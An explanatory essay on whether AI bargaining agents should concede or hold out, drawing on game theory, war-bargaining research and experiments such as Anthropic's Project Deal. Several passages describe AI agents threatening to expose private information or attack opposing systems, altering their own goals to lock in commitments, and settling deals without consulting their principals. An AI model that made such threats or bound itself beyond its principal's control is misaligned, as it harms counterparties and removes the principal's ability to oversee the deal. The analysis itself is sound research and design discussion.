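# When AI agents should concede rather than escalate in adversarial bargaining

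## How bargaining, threats and delegation work

In bargaining, parties with partly opposed interests try to agree on who gets what. It becomes adversarial when one of them can gain by bluffing, holding out or making threats. People and companies now delegate some bargaining to AI agents, programs that run on large language models and can write offers, answer counteroffers and close deals on their own. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses such agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. If the other side rejects the agent's terms, the agent has to give way or hold out, and holding out can lead to a conflict in which both principals lose more than the disputed item was worth.

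Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an office marketplace in which copies of its model Claude bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. The sale of a used bicycle shows the parts of the problem. Rowan, an employee, wanted a bike and could spend up to $100. Celine, a colleague, had a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repair. Her agent asked for about $75. Rowan's agent pointed to the worn tyres and the latch and offered $55. Celine's agent suggested $65, and Rowan's agent accepted.

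Each of these figures was a demand, meaning the terms a side says it will accept. A concession is accepting less than one's current demand, from a small price cut to giving up the disputed thing entirely. Both agents made one. If either had kept to its opening price after the other refused it, that would have been firmness. The disagreement outcome is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. Here, Celine would have kept a broken bike and Rowan would have kept the money.

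The sale was friendly, but suppose Rowan's agent had announced that it would post complaints under everything Celine listed unless the price fell to $55. The complaints would hurt Celine, but they would also discourage other sellers from dealing with Rowan, and they would not get Rowan a bike. This is a threat, which means a declared intention to harm the other side unless it complies, where carrying it out also harms the threatener. If Celine's agent replied with complaints about Rowan, the dispute would escalate, meaning it would become more intense or more damaging. Software engineers often use "escalate" for passing a decision from an agent to its principal or another human. That is nearly the opposite, so "referral" is a safer name for it. The agents in *Project Deal* made no referrals and settled everything without consulting the people they represented, which Anthropic does not recommend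 for real use.

### The game of chicken

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Their standard model of a standoff is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. The one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both may die. The table below shows possible payoffs for a dispute of this kind, with the payoff to the agent's own principal first in each cell.

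| | Other side yields | Other side stays firm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 5 and 5 | 2 and 8 |
| Agent stays firm | 8 and 2 | −10 and −10 |

If the opponent yields, the agent gets 8 by staying firm and 5 by yielding; if the opponent stays firm, the agent gets −10 by staying firm and 2 by yielding. The agent therefore needs to estimate the probability *q* that the opponent will yield. Staying firm averages 8*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 18*q* − 10, and yielding averages 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 3*q* + 2. Staying firm is better on average only when *q* is above 0.8. An agent that is 75 per cent sure its opponent will yield should still yield itself, because yielding would average 4.25 and staying firm 3.5.

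In the table, an agent that stays firm against a firm opponent ends up 12 points worse off than if it had yielded (−10 rather than 2), while one that stays firm against a yielding opponent ends up 3 points better off (8 rather than 5). The threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which is 12/15, or 0.8. If the crash is worse, at −25 instead of −10, the loss grows to 27 and the threshold rises to 0.9. If the prize doubles, so that the peaceful splits are 10 and 10 or 16 and 4, and the crash stays at −10, the threshold falls to 0.7. If the prize and the crash both double, it stays at 0.8. The threshold therefore depends on the size of the possible loss relative to the possible gain, and high stakes alone don't favor either firmness or yielding.

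The opponent can do the same calculation, which makes the game harder than a simple bet. It has two stable outcomes in which one side is firm and the other yields, and each side prefers the one in which it is firm. In a third stable outcome, both choose at random and yield 80 per cent of the time. They then crash in 4 per cent of their encounters and average 4.4 points each, less than the 5 they would get if both simply yielded. Most bargaining tactics are attempts to change *q*. If an agent convinces its opponent that it will never yield, the opponent's best reply is to yield, and the agent collects 8. A reputation for always yielding lets the opponent stand firm and collect the 8 instead.

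### Why conflict happens when a deal would suit both sides

Unlike Chicken, which allows only two moves, haggling over a bike allows a compromise at every dollar, so it is not obvious why bargainers would ever end up in a conflict that hurts them both. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks this question about wars. He begins with the fact that both sides lose something by fighting, so some settlement almost always exists that both would prefer. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show what kept them from reaching such a settlement, not just that each expected to gain by fighting. Fearon finds three possible obstacles.

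Private information, combined with a motive to misstate it, is the most important obstacle in everyday bargaining. Each side knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that the other does not. In Fearon's example, two sides can divide $100 between them, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. If each is certain it would win, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them $80. At least one side must be wrong, but they cannot resolve the disagreement just by talking, because a side gets better terms when its opponent overrates it. Weak sides therefore have reason to claim to be strong, which makes a truthful statement of strength no more convincing than a bluff.

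Liang and Xu tested AI agents on a commercial version of this problem, in which a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller who did not. The study covered 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the game-theoretic solution, which already allows for the hidden information. With a charge for delay, the slow haggling used up between 21 and 34 per cent of the value the two sides could have shared. Neither side could threaten the other, which probably helps explain why the waste came from delay and hardly ever from breakdown.

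The next obstacle Fearon identifies is the inability to commit. A deal that suits both sides now can still fail because one of them would gain by breaking it later. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would happily promise not to inform on him. Both know that the prisoner would have no reason to keep the promise once free, so the release does not take place. Fearon explains preventive war in the same way. A declining state attacks a rising one because the rising state cannot commit to moderation once it is strong. *Conflict*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, applies the point to AI agents and includes shifts in relative power among the things that could lead them to fight when they might have settled.

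The last obstacle is a stake that nobody can divide, such as a throne or an exclusive licence. Fearon thinks this is the weakest of the three, because the sides can usually compensate the loser with money, bring in a second issue, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by allotting construction contracts by lottery. When such methods fail, the reason is usually something other than the stake itself. For example, a dispute over who should be king of Spain led to the Franco-Prussian War. In principle the two candidates could have alternated, but the custom of the time would have made that unworkable at home. Powell (2006), also writing on war, goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. A coin toss can settle who gets the licence, as long as the loser will honour the result.

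Schelling observed that when two cars meet on a narrow road, the deadlock is worse than it needs to be because drivers have no custom of bidding for the right of way. AI agents with access to a payment account could hold such an auction in a second or two, so stakes that can't be divided, like the right of way, will probably cause them fewer problems than hidden information and promises that nobody can rely on.

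### Threats, warnings and hard bargaining

Not every unwelcome message in a negotiation is a threat. Rowan's agent might have answered the $75 price in any of these ways:

- "I will not go above $55."
- "If you stay at $75, I will buy the other bike on the list."
- "If you stay at $75, I will post complaints about everything you sell."

The refusal to go above $55 is ordinary hard bargaining. It may be a bluff, but it risks only the deal, and if the talks fail, both sides get the disagreement outcome they had from the start. The remark about the other bike is what Schelling calls a warning. The speaker says what he would want to do anyway if the other side refused, so he gives them true information and may spare both sides a mistake. A landowner who says he will call the police on a trespasser is giving a warning, but one who says he will shoot is making a threat, because he would much rather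 not shoot when the moment came.

The complaints are a threat for the same reason. Posting them would leave both Celine and Rowan worse off than a failed sale would. Once the demand has been refused, the threatener has no motive to carry out the threat, so its success depends on the other side believing that he has bound himself to act. Schelling also argues that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the person making it more than the victim. A driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one, and if the owner of the old car believes him, the owner will move. The driver avoids the damage to his own car because a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out.

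Threats between AI agents may involve much more than the price under negotiation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how systems of several AI agents can go wrong, mentions threats to expose private information gathered by surveillance tools, and to launch attacks that cut an opposing system's resources or hinder its operation.

The receiving agent often cannot tell a warning from a threat by the wording. "Lower the price or I will take my business elsewhere" is a warning if the buyer has a better offer and a bluff if not, and only the buyer knows which. A supplier's statement that it will sue over an unpaid invoice is a warning if the suit would pay for itself and a threat if the legal fees exceed the debt. An agent that ignores both warnings and threats will lose deals it should have made, while one that always gives in will invite more threats.

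### What changes when the bargainer is an AI agent

People have long bargained through others, and Schelling explains why this can help. A messenger with fixed instructions cannot be talked into a concession. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. Using AI agents strengthens some of these effects and adds new ones.

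When an AI agent bargains badly, the whole loss falls on its principal. Fearon mentions, but sets aside, a different explanation of war, in which leaders may enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. A human negotiator who blunders risks a fee or a career. An AI agent has neither, so only its training or instructions can make it weigh the principal's losses properly. Liang and Xu found that the weakest models in their study accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, against 0.6 per cent for mid-range models and none for the best. The principal may not notice a worse deal. In another run of *Project Deal*, a smaller Claude model sold Celine's bike to the same buyer for $38 instead of $65. Yet across the experiment, employees rated the smaller model's deals about as fair as the larger model's (4.06 against 4.05, where 4 means fair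 to both sides).

Delegation also lets a principal choose how patient its agent acts. In classical bargaining theory, the party that can wait longer gets better terms, and how long it can wait depends on its situation. Liang and Xu, however, could instruct an agent to bargain as if delay hurt its principal more or less than it really did. This announced patience accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in who got what that their design explained. Instructions about manner seem to matter much less. After adjusting for the higher initial prices that aggressive sellers asked, Anthropic found that employees' instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. The two results are compatible because a patience figure that both agents can see, unlike a tough tone, changes the terms each should accept.

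One model also serves a great many principals, so an opponent can learn its policy. Only a few regular counterparts know a human negotiator's habits, but anyone who pays for access to a commercial model can rehearse against it a thousand times before the real negotiation. Models' bargaining habits differ widely. When Liang and Xu had models bargain against copies of themselves under the same instructions, the buyer's share of the gains averaged 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. The maker's name is a better guide to OpenAI's models, which all fell between 38 and 42 per cent, than to Qwen's, which ranged from 53 to 91. Opponents may also learn during the bargaining itself. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) studies negotiating agents that simulate the other side and adjust from one negotiation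 to the next, and it criticises fixed policies, however well trained, as potentially far too cautious for repeated dealings.

In the chicken game, the opponent no longer has to guess *q* and can measure it. A policy's exploitability is the amount that an opponent who knows the policy can gain at the principal's expense. An agent that always yields earns its principal 5 points against another yielder but 2 against an opponent who has learned that it always yields, a loss of 3 points per dispute. Every other customer of the same model can be exploited in the same way.

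The interests of a model's customers can also differ. A union that negotiates with many employers can truthfully say that conceding to one would badly weaken its position with the rest, which Schelling counts as a bargaining advantage. The maker of a widely used model has a similar reason to want it to be firm. But if neither side concedes in a dispute, the customer the model represents there suffers the harm, while most of the benefit of the model's reputation for firmness goes to other customers.

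Sometimes the opponent is a copy of the same model, as in the all-Opus runs of *Project Deal*. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports an argument from decision theory that such cases call for different reasoning. If two copies are bound to choose alike, the chicken game can only end with both yielding, for 5 each, or neither yielding, for −10 each, so yielding is better. Philosophers dispute the argument, and copies with different instructions and principals may not choose alike.

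Finally, the other side may be able to inspect an AI agent's commitments. People have no simple and universal way to bind themselves, as Schelling remarks, so they rely on contracts, reputation and public statements. But the other side can in principle read a computer program, or run it on test cases to see what it does. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how agents could use this transparency. One agent might adopt a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in. Otherwise, the program accepts no less than half and fights if the two disagree. The other agent could examine this program and choose its own in response.

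Inspection of this kind would address two of Fearon's obstacles, since a side could show what it is willing to do and prove that it will keep its word. It would help those making threats just as much. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays and is more effective if the attacker can guarantee to restore them on payment. Most of this is still theoretical. The same survey found no practical use of agents reading one another's code, and DiGiovanni's model assumes perfectly credible commitments and no private information, conditions that real agents do not meet.

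### Five views of when an agent should concede

Researchers and designers have drawn five different conclusions from all this.

1. An agent should refuse to give in to threats, and make that refusal known, because nobody gains by threatening a party that will not pay.
2. An agent should give way whenever the conflict it can expect from holding out would cost its principal more than the concession.
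3. An agent should concede part of the way, by a rule fixed in advance, so that it can reach agreement without rewarding extreme demands.
4. Designers should worry less about how much an agent concedes and more about what happens when bargaining fails, so that a breakdown, or a threat carried out, does less damage.
5. An agent should refer serious concessions to its principal, who will have to live with them.

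## The case for standing firm against threats

The case for refusing threats rests on Schelling's idea that a bargainer can gain by giving up the option to yield. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe he will stop at $16,000. Saying so does little to convince her, because she knows he would rather pay more than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him, so he really would refuse. If the seller prefers $16,000 to keeping the house, she does best to accept.

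In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls noticing that haggling usually leaves a range of prices that both sides prefer to no deal. At any price in that range, at least one side could concede more, and the other side knows it, so the range alone doesn't determine the final price. A side that can no longer concede does determine it. In the chicken game, an agent that can no longer yield leaves its opponent to choose between yielding for 2 points and crashing for −10.

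A commitment to stand firm works only if the opponent learns of it while there is still time to yield, and believes it. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* gives the example of pedestrians who make trucks stop by walking out against the lights. Schelling adds that seeming fully rational and in control does not always help. A truck driver has more reason to brake for a pedestrian who seems not to have seen the truck.

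People have few ways to bind themselves this firmly, though one is to send a delegate with fixed instructions. An AI agent might do it by changing its own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes two agents dividing $100, one of which has changed its goals so that any share below $80 would be a disaster for it. The other agent will probably let it have the $80. Threateners use the same method when they bind themselves to carry out a threat. The argument for standing firm is that the target should use it too, by binding itself to pay never or rarely and making sure that potential threateners know.

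### How refusal removes the motive for threats

Suppose an attacker gains *g* if the target gives in and loses *k* if the target refuses and the attacker carries out the threat. If the target gives in with probability *a*, the attacker's average gain from a threat is *ag* − (1 − *a*)*k*, which is positive only when *a* is greater than *k*/(*g* + *k*). With *g* = 10 and *k* = 2, this threshold is 1/6, so an attacker who knows that the target gives in less often than that does better by not threatening it.

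The formula requires less firmness when the attacker would lose more by carrying out the threat. Samin's *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* gives the example of a game of chicken in which the fair outcome is worth 2 to each driver, forcing the other driver to swerve is worth 5, and a crash is worth -100. Compared with the fair outcome, an aggressive driver gains 3 if the other swerves and loses 102 if they crash, so the other driver can swerve up to 97 per cent of the time without making aggression worthwhile. Threats that software can carry out with little effort, such as flooding a website with complaints, need to be refused much more often. If *k* is 0.1 instead of 2, the limit on how often to concede falls from one in six to about one in a hundred.

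The formula also assumes that the attacker always carries out a refused threat. An attacker that follows through only half the time loses an average of 1 per refusal instead of 2, and the limit drops to one in eleven. An attacker that only bluffs loses nothing and can try again with new wording. If an agent gives in one time in seven and does not remember earlier attempts, an attacker that bluffs ten times has a 79 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Agents without memory therefore have reason to refuse nearly every threat.

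Someone who expects only one threat in their lifetime can reasonably give up 10 points to avoid losing 50. A model with thousands of customers cannot treat the choice as a single case, because its copies all give in with roughly the same probability. An attacker can measure that probability by testing threats on the model beforehand. Conceding saves one customer 40 points, but it makes threatening the others profitable.

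Some decision theorists argue for refusing threats without relying on reputation. Under causal decision theory, one of the two standard accounts of rational choice, an agent picks the act with the best effects from now on. Refusing cannot undo a threat that has already been made, so the agent concedes if conceding means losing 10 and refusing means losing 50. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that the agent should instead choose the output of its whole decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome.

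They illustrate the difference with a dilemma between two people who reason in exactly the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, that person gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal reasoners both defect, since defecting adds $1,000 whatever the other does, and they get $1,000 each. Functional reasoners see that the same procedure will produce both choices, so they cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

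A blackmailer who can predict the target is in effect running the target's decision procedure too. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and a reliable predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum. A blackmailer who wants money will therefore make the threat if he foresees that the target will pay, and has no reason to make it if he foresees a refusal. The comparison is close to literal for a language model, because an attacker with access can run the same model, although the copies share a probability of paying rather than a fixed answer.

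Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, reach the same result for a blackmailer who uses a computer virus. Once the virus has been released, refusing is worse than paying, so an agent that weighs only its current options will pay. An updateless agent, an idea they credit to Wei Dai, chooses its policy before taking its observations into account. The best policy is to refuse, so the agent refuses even after the virus appears.

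Developers can adopt a policy of refusing threats without settling which decision theory is correct. Soares and Fallenstein point out that even an agent following causal decision theory would pay to bind itself to refusal if it knew that someone was about to steal its source code. A developer who trains a model before release also chooses before the threats arrive, when a policy of refusal can still affect who makes them.

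A reader of Samin's essay found a gap in the argument. The target expects the attacker to adapt to its policy of refusal, but the attacker could equally ignore the policy, threaten everyone, and expect targets to adapt to that. Each side does best if only the other adapts. The reader grants that some factors may favour the targets, such as possible cooperation among them, but thinks other factors may favour the attackers.

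### What stubbornness costs when both sides have it

The problem gets worse when it is unclear which side is making the threat. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* points out that blackmail is hard to define. A player who insists on at least $80 out of $100 seems close to a blackmailer, while one who asks for $50 seems reasonable, and a barista who will not hand over a latte for less than $3.95 is just selling coffee. Yet all three withhold something until they get their price. If two agents each consider their own demand fair and the other's extortionate, both may stand firm in good faith.

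*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two players dividing a sum of money. Each player may be a stubborn type, who will never take less than a certain share, or an ordinary one pretending to be stubborn, and neither knows which the other is. An ordinary player who stops pretending has to accept the other's terms, so each waits for the other to give in.

Suppose both demand 60 per cent and discount the future at a rate of 0.1 a year, which makes a dollar next year worth about 90 cents today. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model, derives how fast each player gives way from what the other gains and loses by waiting:

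1. A player who concedes now gets 0.4 of the total, which is what the other's demand leaves.
2. Waiting delays that 0.4, at a cost of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a year.
3. If the other player concedes first, the one who waited gets 0.6 instead of 0.4, a gain of 0.2.
4. The cost and the expected gain balance when the other player concedes at a rate of 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2 a year.

In general, a player's rate of concession is the opponent's discount rate, times the share that the player's demand leaves the opponent, divided by the amount by which the two demands together exceed the total available. At this rate, the opponent's loss from waiting equals its expected gain from waiting. If the player conceded faster, the opponent would always wait, and if the player conceded more slowly, the opponent would give up at once.

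At a rate of 0.2, each player has about an 18 per cent chance of conceding within a year, and half of these disputes are still open after 21 months. The delay cancels everything an ordinary player could gain by holding out, so such a player can expect only the 40 per cent it would have got by conceding on the first day, and the two players together lose more than a fifth of the total. If both demand 70 per cent, each can expect only 30 per cent, and together they lose more than two-fifths. AI agents would not avoid the loss by bargaining faster. If delay harms them within seconds instead of months, they concede proportionally faster and still lose the same fraction.

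A player's reputation for stubbornness grows the longer it holds out. If each player has a 1 per cent chance of being truly stubborn at the start, the chance rises to 7 per cent for a player that has held out for ten years and 55 per cent for one that has held out for twenty. By year 23, any ordinary player will have conceded.

A reputation for stubbornness helps a player when the other side lacks one. In the model, if one player is 10 per cent likely to be stubborn and the other 1 per cent, the second concedes immediately nine times in ten, and the first gets 58 per cent of the surplus on average. Developers therefore have a motive to give their agents this reputation, but if they all succeed equally, each agent's average share returns to 40 per cent.

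Modest demands are easier to hold to than greedy ones. Suppose one player asks for 50 per cent and the other for 60, and each is 1 per cent likely to be stubborn. The greedier player then concedes at once 60 per cent of the time and averages 50 per cent, the same as if it had accepted its opponent's terms at the start. Abreu and Gul prove that if players can choose among many possible demands and stubborn types are very rare, delay almost disappears. The shares then depend on patience, and equally patient players get about half each.

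People behave broadly as the model predicts. When Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer added stubborn types to a laboratory version in *Bargaining and reputation* (2015), other participants copied the stubborn types' demands.

### Commitment races

If the side with the firmer commitment does better, each side will want to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents that care only about future consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to lose. An agent that commits early can control another such agent that learns of the commitment before making its own, so each has a reason to commit before thinking carefully.

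Kokotajlo's example illustrates a danger of training agents to refuse threats. Two AIs each decide, early in their development, to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair split. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war, although neither meant to extort anything.

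In DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, it can take time for each side to verify what the other has committed to. Suppose two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource. Both may do this before either finds out about the other's commitment, and the demands then add up to 120 per cent. Unlike an ordinary player in Abreu and Gul's model, these successors cannot eventually concede.

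Two AIs may make incompatible commitments even when each could include an exception to prevent this. For example, each could demand 60 per cent unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an opponent that reads this exception learns that a large demand will make the AI back off, and so has a reason to make one. An AI that foresees this may leave the exception out.

Looking at the other side's commitment first creates a similar problem. Imagine that Alice's agent has registered its bargaining program on a trusted server, and that the program can detect whether Bob's agent read it before choosing its own. Alice's agent can include a rule to demand more if Bob's agent looked, because an agent that looks is probably planning to adapt. Bob's agent might then get 30 per cent if it looks. If it commits blindly to 60 per cent, it gets 60 per cent if Alice's agent accommodates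 it and nothing if they clash. The blind commitment is better on average whenever Alice's agent is more than 50 per cent likely to accommodate it. DiGiovanni adds that an agent may even close its own information channel to show that the other side's early commitment cannot influence it, and that this is risky because the other side may do the same.

Updateless agents have this problem too. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni argues that two agents who both disregard each other's demands are back in a simultaneous-move game of chicken. Even if they share a decision theory, their choices may not match, because they may model the situation differently or attend to different evidence.

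Samin is more optimistic and sees no advantage in committing first against a well-designed agent, because that agent can respond to a demand the same way no matter when it arrives. This should discourage an opponent that foresees the response, but it does not help against one that expected the agent to give in and has already committed itself.

Neither Kokotajlo nor DiGiovanni thinks disaster is the most likely result. DiGiovanni expects capable agents mostly to avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more opponents will accept fair demands than aggressive ones. Kokotajlo answers the objection that damaging fights are rare among people by arguing that hardly anyone can take up a lifelong vow of revenge at will, whereas an AI could do so by altering its code. Fear of a bad reputation may also restrain AIs less than it restrains people, especially if the AIs do not expect to live among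 equally powerful agents.

### Opponents that refusal cannot deter

The deterrence formula assumes that the attacker loses *k* by carrying out a refused threat. If the attacker would gain instead, refusing does not remove its motive. One of Samin's readers gives the example of a bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. This is what Schelling calls a warning, and an owner who resists it as if it were a threat will lose the house.

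Standing firm is harder to justify against attackers who benefit from a reputation for ruthlessness. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions mafia members who gain respect and school bullies who gain status by carrying out threats. It still predicts that following through damages the threatener's standing more often than not. But an attacker with many victims has a reputation to protect by punishing a refusal, just as a model with many customers has one to protect by refusing a demand.

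Refusal also fails to deter an attacker who does not know about it. Someone who sends the same demand to a million addresses decides whether to continue based on how often victims give in overall. Suppose victims give in 30 per cent of the time and threats are profitable whenever the rate is above one in six. If a fifth of the victims switch to an agent that never gives in, the rate falls to 24 per cent, and the attacker still threatens everyone, including those who refuse. About 44 per cent of victims would have to use the agent before the attacks stopped being profitable. An attacker who could tell which victims used it would leave them alone at a much lower level of adoption, so a developer with such a policy has good reason to publicise it.

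Some dangers look like threats but have no strategy behind them. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder because it will roll whether or not drivers swerve. Samin agrees about natural boulders but would not swerve for one that somebody had rolled to make drivers swerve. The driver may not be able to tell the two apart. Another reader observes that companies already use something like the deliberately rolled boulder when they send out customer service staff with no authority to discuss terms. An AI agent might also meet a faulty program that repeats a demand and retaliates automatically, with nobody watching. Refusing will not change the program's behavior, and the agent's principal will bear the damage.

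How much these cases matter depends on how common they are. In the earlier example, an attacker demands 10 and threatens a harm of 50. An agent that always pays loses 10 to every attacker. An agent that always refuses loses 50 to each attacker it fails to deter, so it does better if fewer than one in five of the attackers who would threaten a paying agent would also threaten it. If the harm is 1,000, the share must be below one in a hundred. Refusal is therefore hardest to defend when the harm is very large compared with the demand, unless something else limits the damage, such as a surrogate goal that draws threats away from what the principal values.

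## The case for giving way when conflict costs more

If refusing a demand could do a hundred times more damage than meeting it, the value of setting an example by refusing is unlikely to make up the difference. Supporters of giving way when conflict would do more damage start from such cases and make the same comparison in every dispute. If the principal would lose *C* by giving way and *D* in a conflict, the agent should give way once the chance that holding out leads to conflict exceeds *C*/*D*. This is another form of the chicken threshold.

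### What a fight is worth

Suppose two agents dispute a prize of 100. Each has an even chance of winning it in a fight, but each would lose 15 by fighting, even if it won. A fight is worth 50 − 15 = 35 to each side on average. Each should prefer any share above 35, so any split that gives one side between 35 and 65 is better for both than fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width, 30, is the sum of those two losses of 15, so the more destructive the fight, the more settlements both sides should prefer to it.

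The range depends on the odds of winning. An agent with a 30 per cent chance of winning values the fight at 15, and the range runs from 15 to 45. It should accept 20 if it can get no more, even though that is well below an equal share, but it should refuse 10 because fighting would be worth more. Fearon also points out that costs matter relative to the prize. If two companies dispute a $50 refund and arbitration would cost each of them $200, even a company certain to win would lose $150 by arbitrating and would do better to give up the refund.

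Overconfidence narrows the range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 60 per cent, each values the fight at 45, and only splits between 45 and 55 remain. At 65 per cent each, no split leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, argues that two fully rational parties with the same information would agree on the odds. An agent that expects to win easily should therefore ask why its opponent is still willing to fight. The opponent may be bluffing, or it may know something the agent doesn't. If the agent lowers its estimate from 65 to 55 per cent as a result, it should settle for 40 rather than insist on 50.

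### How holding out uses up the prize

In Fearon's model, the fight happens once and has a fixed cost. Lawsuits and price wars are more like what game theorists call a war of attrition, in which both sides keep paying until one quits and the other takes the prize. The biologist John Maynard Smith first used the model to study conflicts between animals, and *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) gives the basic version.

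If the prize is worth *V* to each side and each side loses *c* for every day it stays in the conflict, then in the equilibrium where both sides fight, each quits at a rate of *c*/*V* per day. At that rate, the other side's expected gain from waiting equals what it loses by waiting, as in Abreu and Gul's model.

With a prize of 100 and a cost of 10 a day, each side concedes at a rate of 0.1 a day, and the contest lasts five days on average. Each side spends 50 on average, so together they spend the equivalent of the whole prize. Each side wins half the time, so its average gain is 50 − 50 = 0. One contest in twenty lasts longer than 15 days, and the two sides then spend more than 300 in total. Lowering the cost to 1 a day doesn't help, because the average contest then lasts 50 days and still uses up 100.

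An agent that quits on the first day also gets 0, so it loses nothing on average by conceding at once, and it leaves the prize intact for the other side. Levin notes that the game has equilibria in which one side leaves immediately and the other would never leave. Nothing is wasted in these equilibria, but one side has to leave and accept 0.

The side with less at stake is the obvious one to give way. Yet in Levin's example, where the prize is worth 5 to one player and 10 to the other, the player who values it less wins two-thirds of the contests that both decide to fight. Levin finds this strange and suggests that in reality the player with less at stake might drop out immediately. Myatt (2005) supports a version of that guess, showing that if there is even a tiny chance that a player can never quit, the side that looks weaker almost always quits at once, although it may value the prize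 more. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2021), in *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information*, find that the equilibrium in which both sides choose at random when to quit disappears once the costs of fighting vary randomly and the sides get different payoffs from quitting.

Even a difference between the two sides that doesn't affect the payoffs can settle who yields. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) show that when each side knows only its own value for the prize, such a difference can support equilibria in which the two behave very differently. AI agents could use this by adopting a convention, such as having the agent that claimed a resource later give way.

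Levin also shows that a player cannot sensibly plan to fight until a certain date and then quit. An opponent who expects this will hold out past that date, so the player would go through the whole fight and lose anyway. A principal who tells an agent to spend up to $500 on a dispute and then settle will have this problem if the other side guesses the limit.

Money already spent should not affect the decision. In the example with a prize of 100, an agent that has fought for ten days has spent 100. The eleventh day costs 10 and offers roughly a 10 per cent chance of winning 100, just as the first day did. The agent cannot recover the earlier 100 whether it stays or leaves, so The Incidental Economist's *War of Attrition* calls such costs irrelevant to current play. The agent may still have learned something about its opponent over the ten days. If some opponents never quit, as in Abreu and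 Gul's model, an opponent that has lasted ten days is more likely to be one of them, which gives the agent more reason to leave than it had at the start.

### Why backing down can become harder

Leaders in a crisis may find it harder to back down as time passes. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, treats a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses what was in dispute and also suffers political damage. Fearon calls this damage audience costs and assumes that it grows as the confrontation goes on.

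Audience costs make threats more believable, because a leader who would suffer for bluffing has less reason to bluff. But they may also make war look better than retreat to both leaders before either has learned how determined the other is. The two may then fight over something that neither would have gone to war for at the beginning. If Fearon is right, a leader loses least by conceding early, before anyone has made a public threat.

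Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats that bound them. They preferred warnings of unspecified "grave consequences", which they could later reinterpret. Voters cared more about whether a policy was wise than whether it matched what the leader had said. In the clearest case of an ultimatum backed by force, the Suez crisis of 1956, Snyder and Borghard judge that the threatening side backed down and its public did not punish it. An earlier survey experiment by Michael Tomz found that people disapprove of hypothetical leaders who fail to carry out threats. Snyder and Borghard reply that a survey draws attention to the broken threat in a way that news coverage may not.

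The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in a 2012 study of great-power crises, argued that democratic leaders avoid tying their own hands and that opponents ignore such commitments when leaders do make them. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, answers that these two claims are hard to reconcile, since leaders have no reason to avoid a commitment that nobody takes seriously. He also cites one of Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Kiderlen, stirred up nationalist feeling over Morocco, and his government suffered serious political damage when it accepted what the public saw as a humiliating defeat.

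*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, a statistical study, estimates audience costs separately for each country. Higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, because it can expect its opponent to back down, but they also discourage others from challenging it. The estimates imply that higher audience costs would make the world more peaceful overall.

Scholars still dispute the size of audience costs, but the historical critics and their opponents agree that leaders try to leave themselves a way out. An AI agent can do the same by stating its concerns without announcing a final offer in front of its principal's other suppliers. Slantchev mentions another reason for discretion: a public threat can also make it harder for the opponent to concede.

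### Frightened opponents and greedy ones

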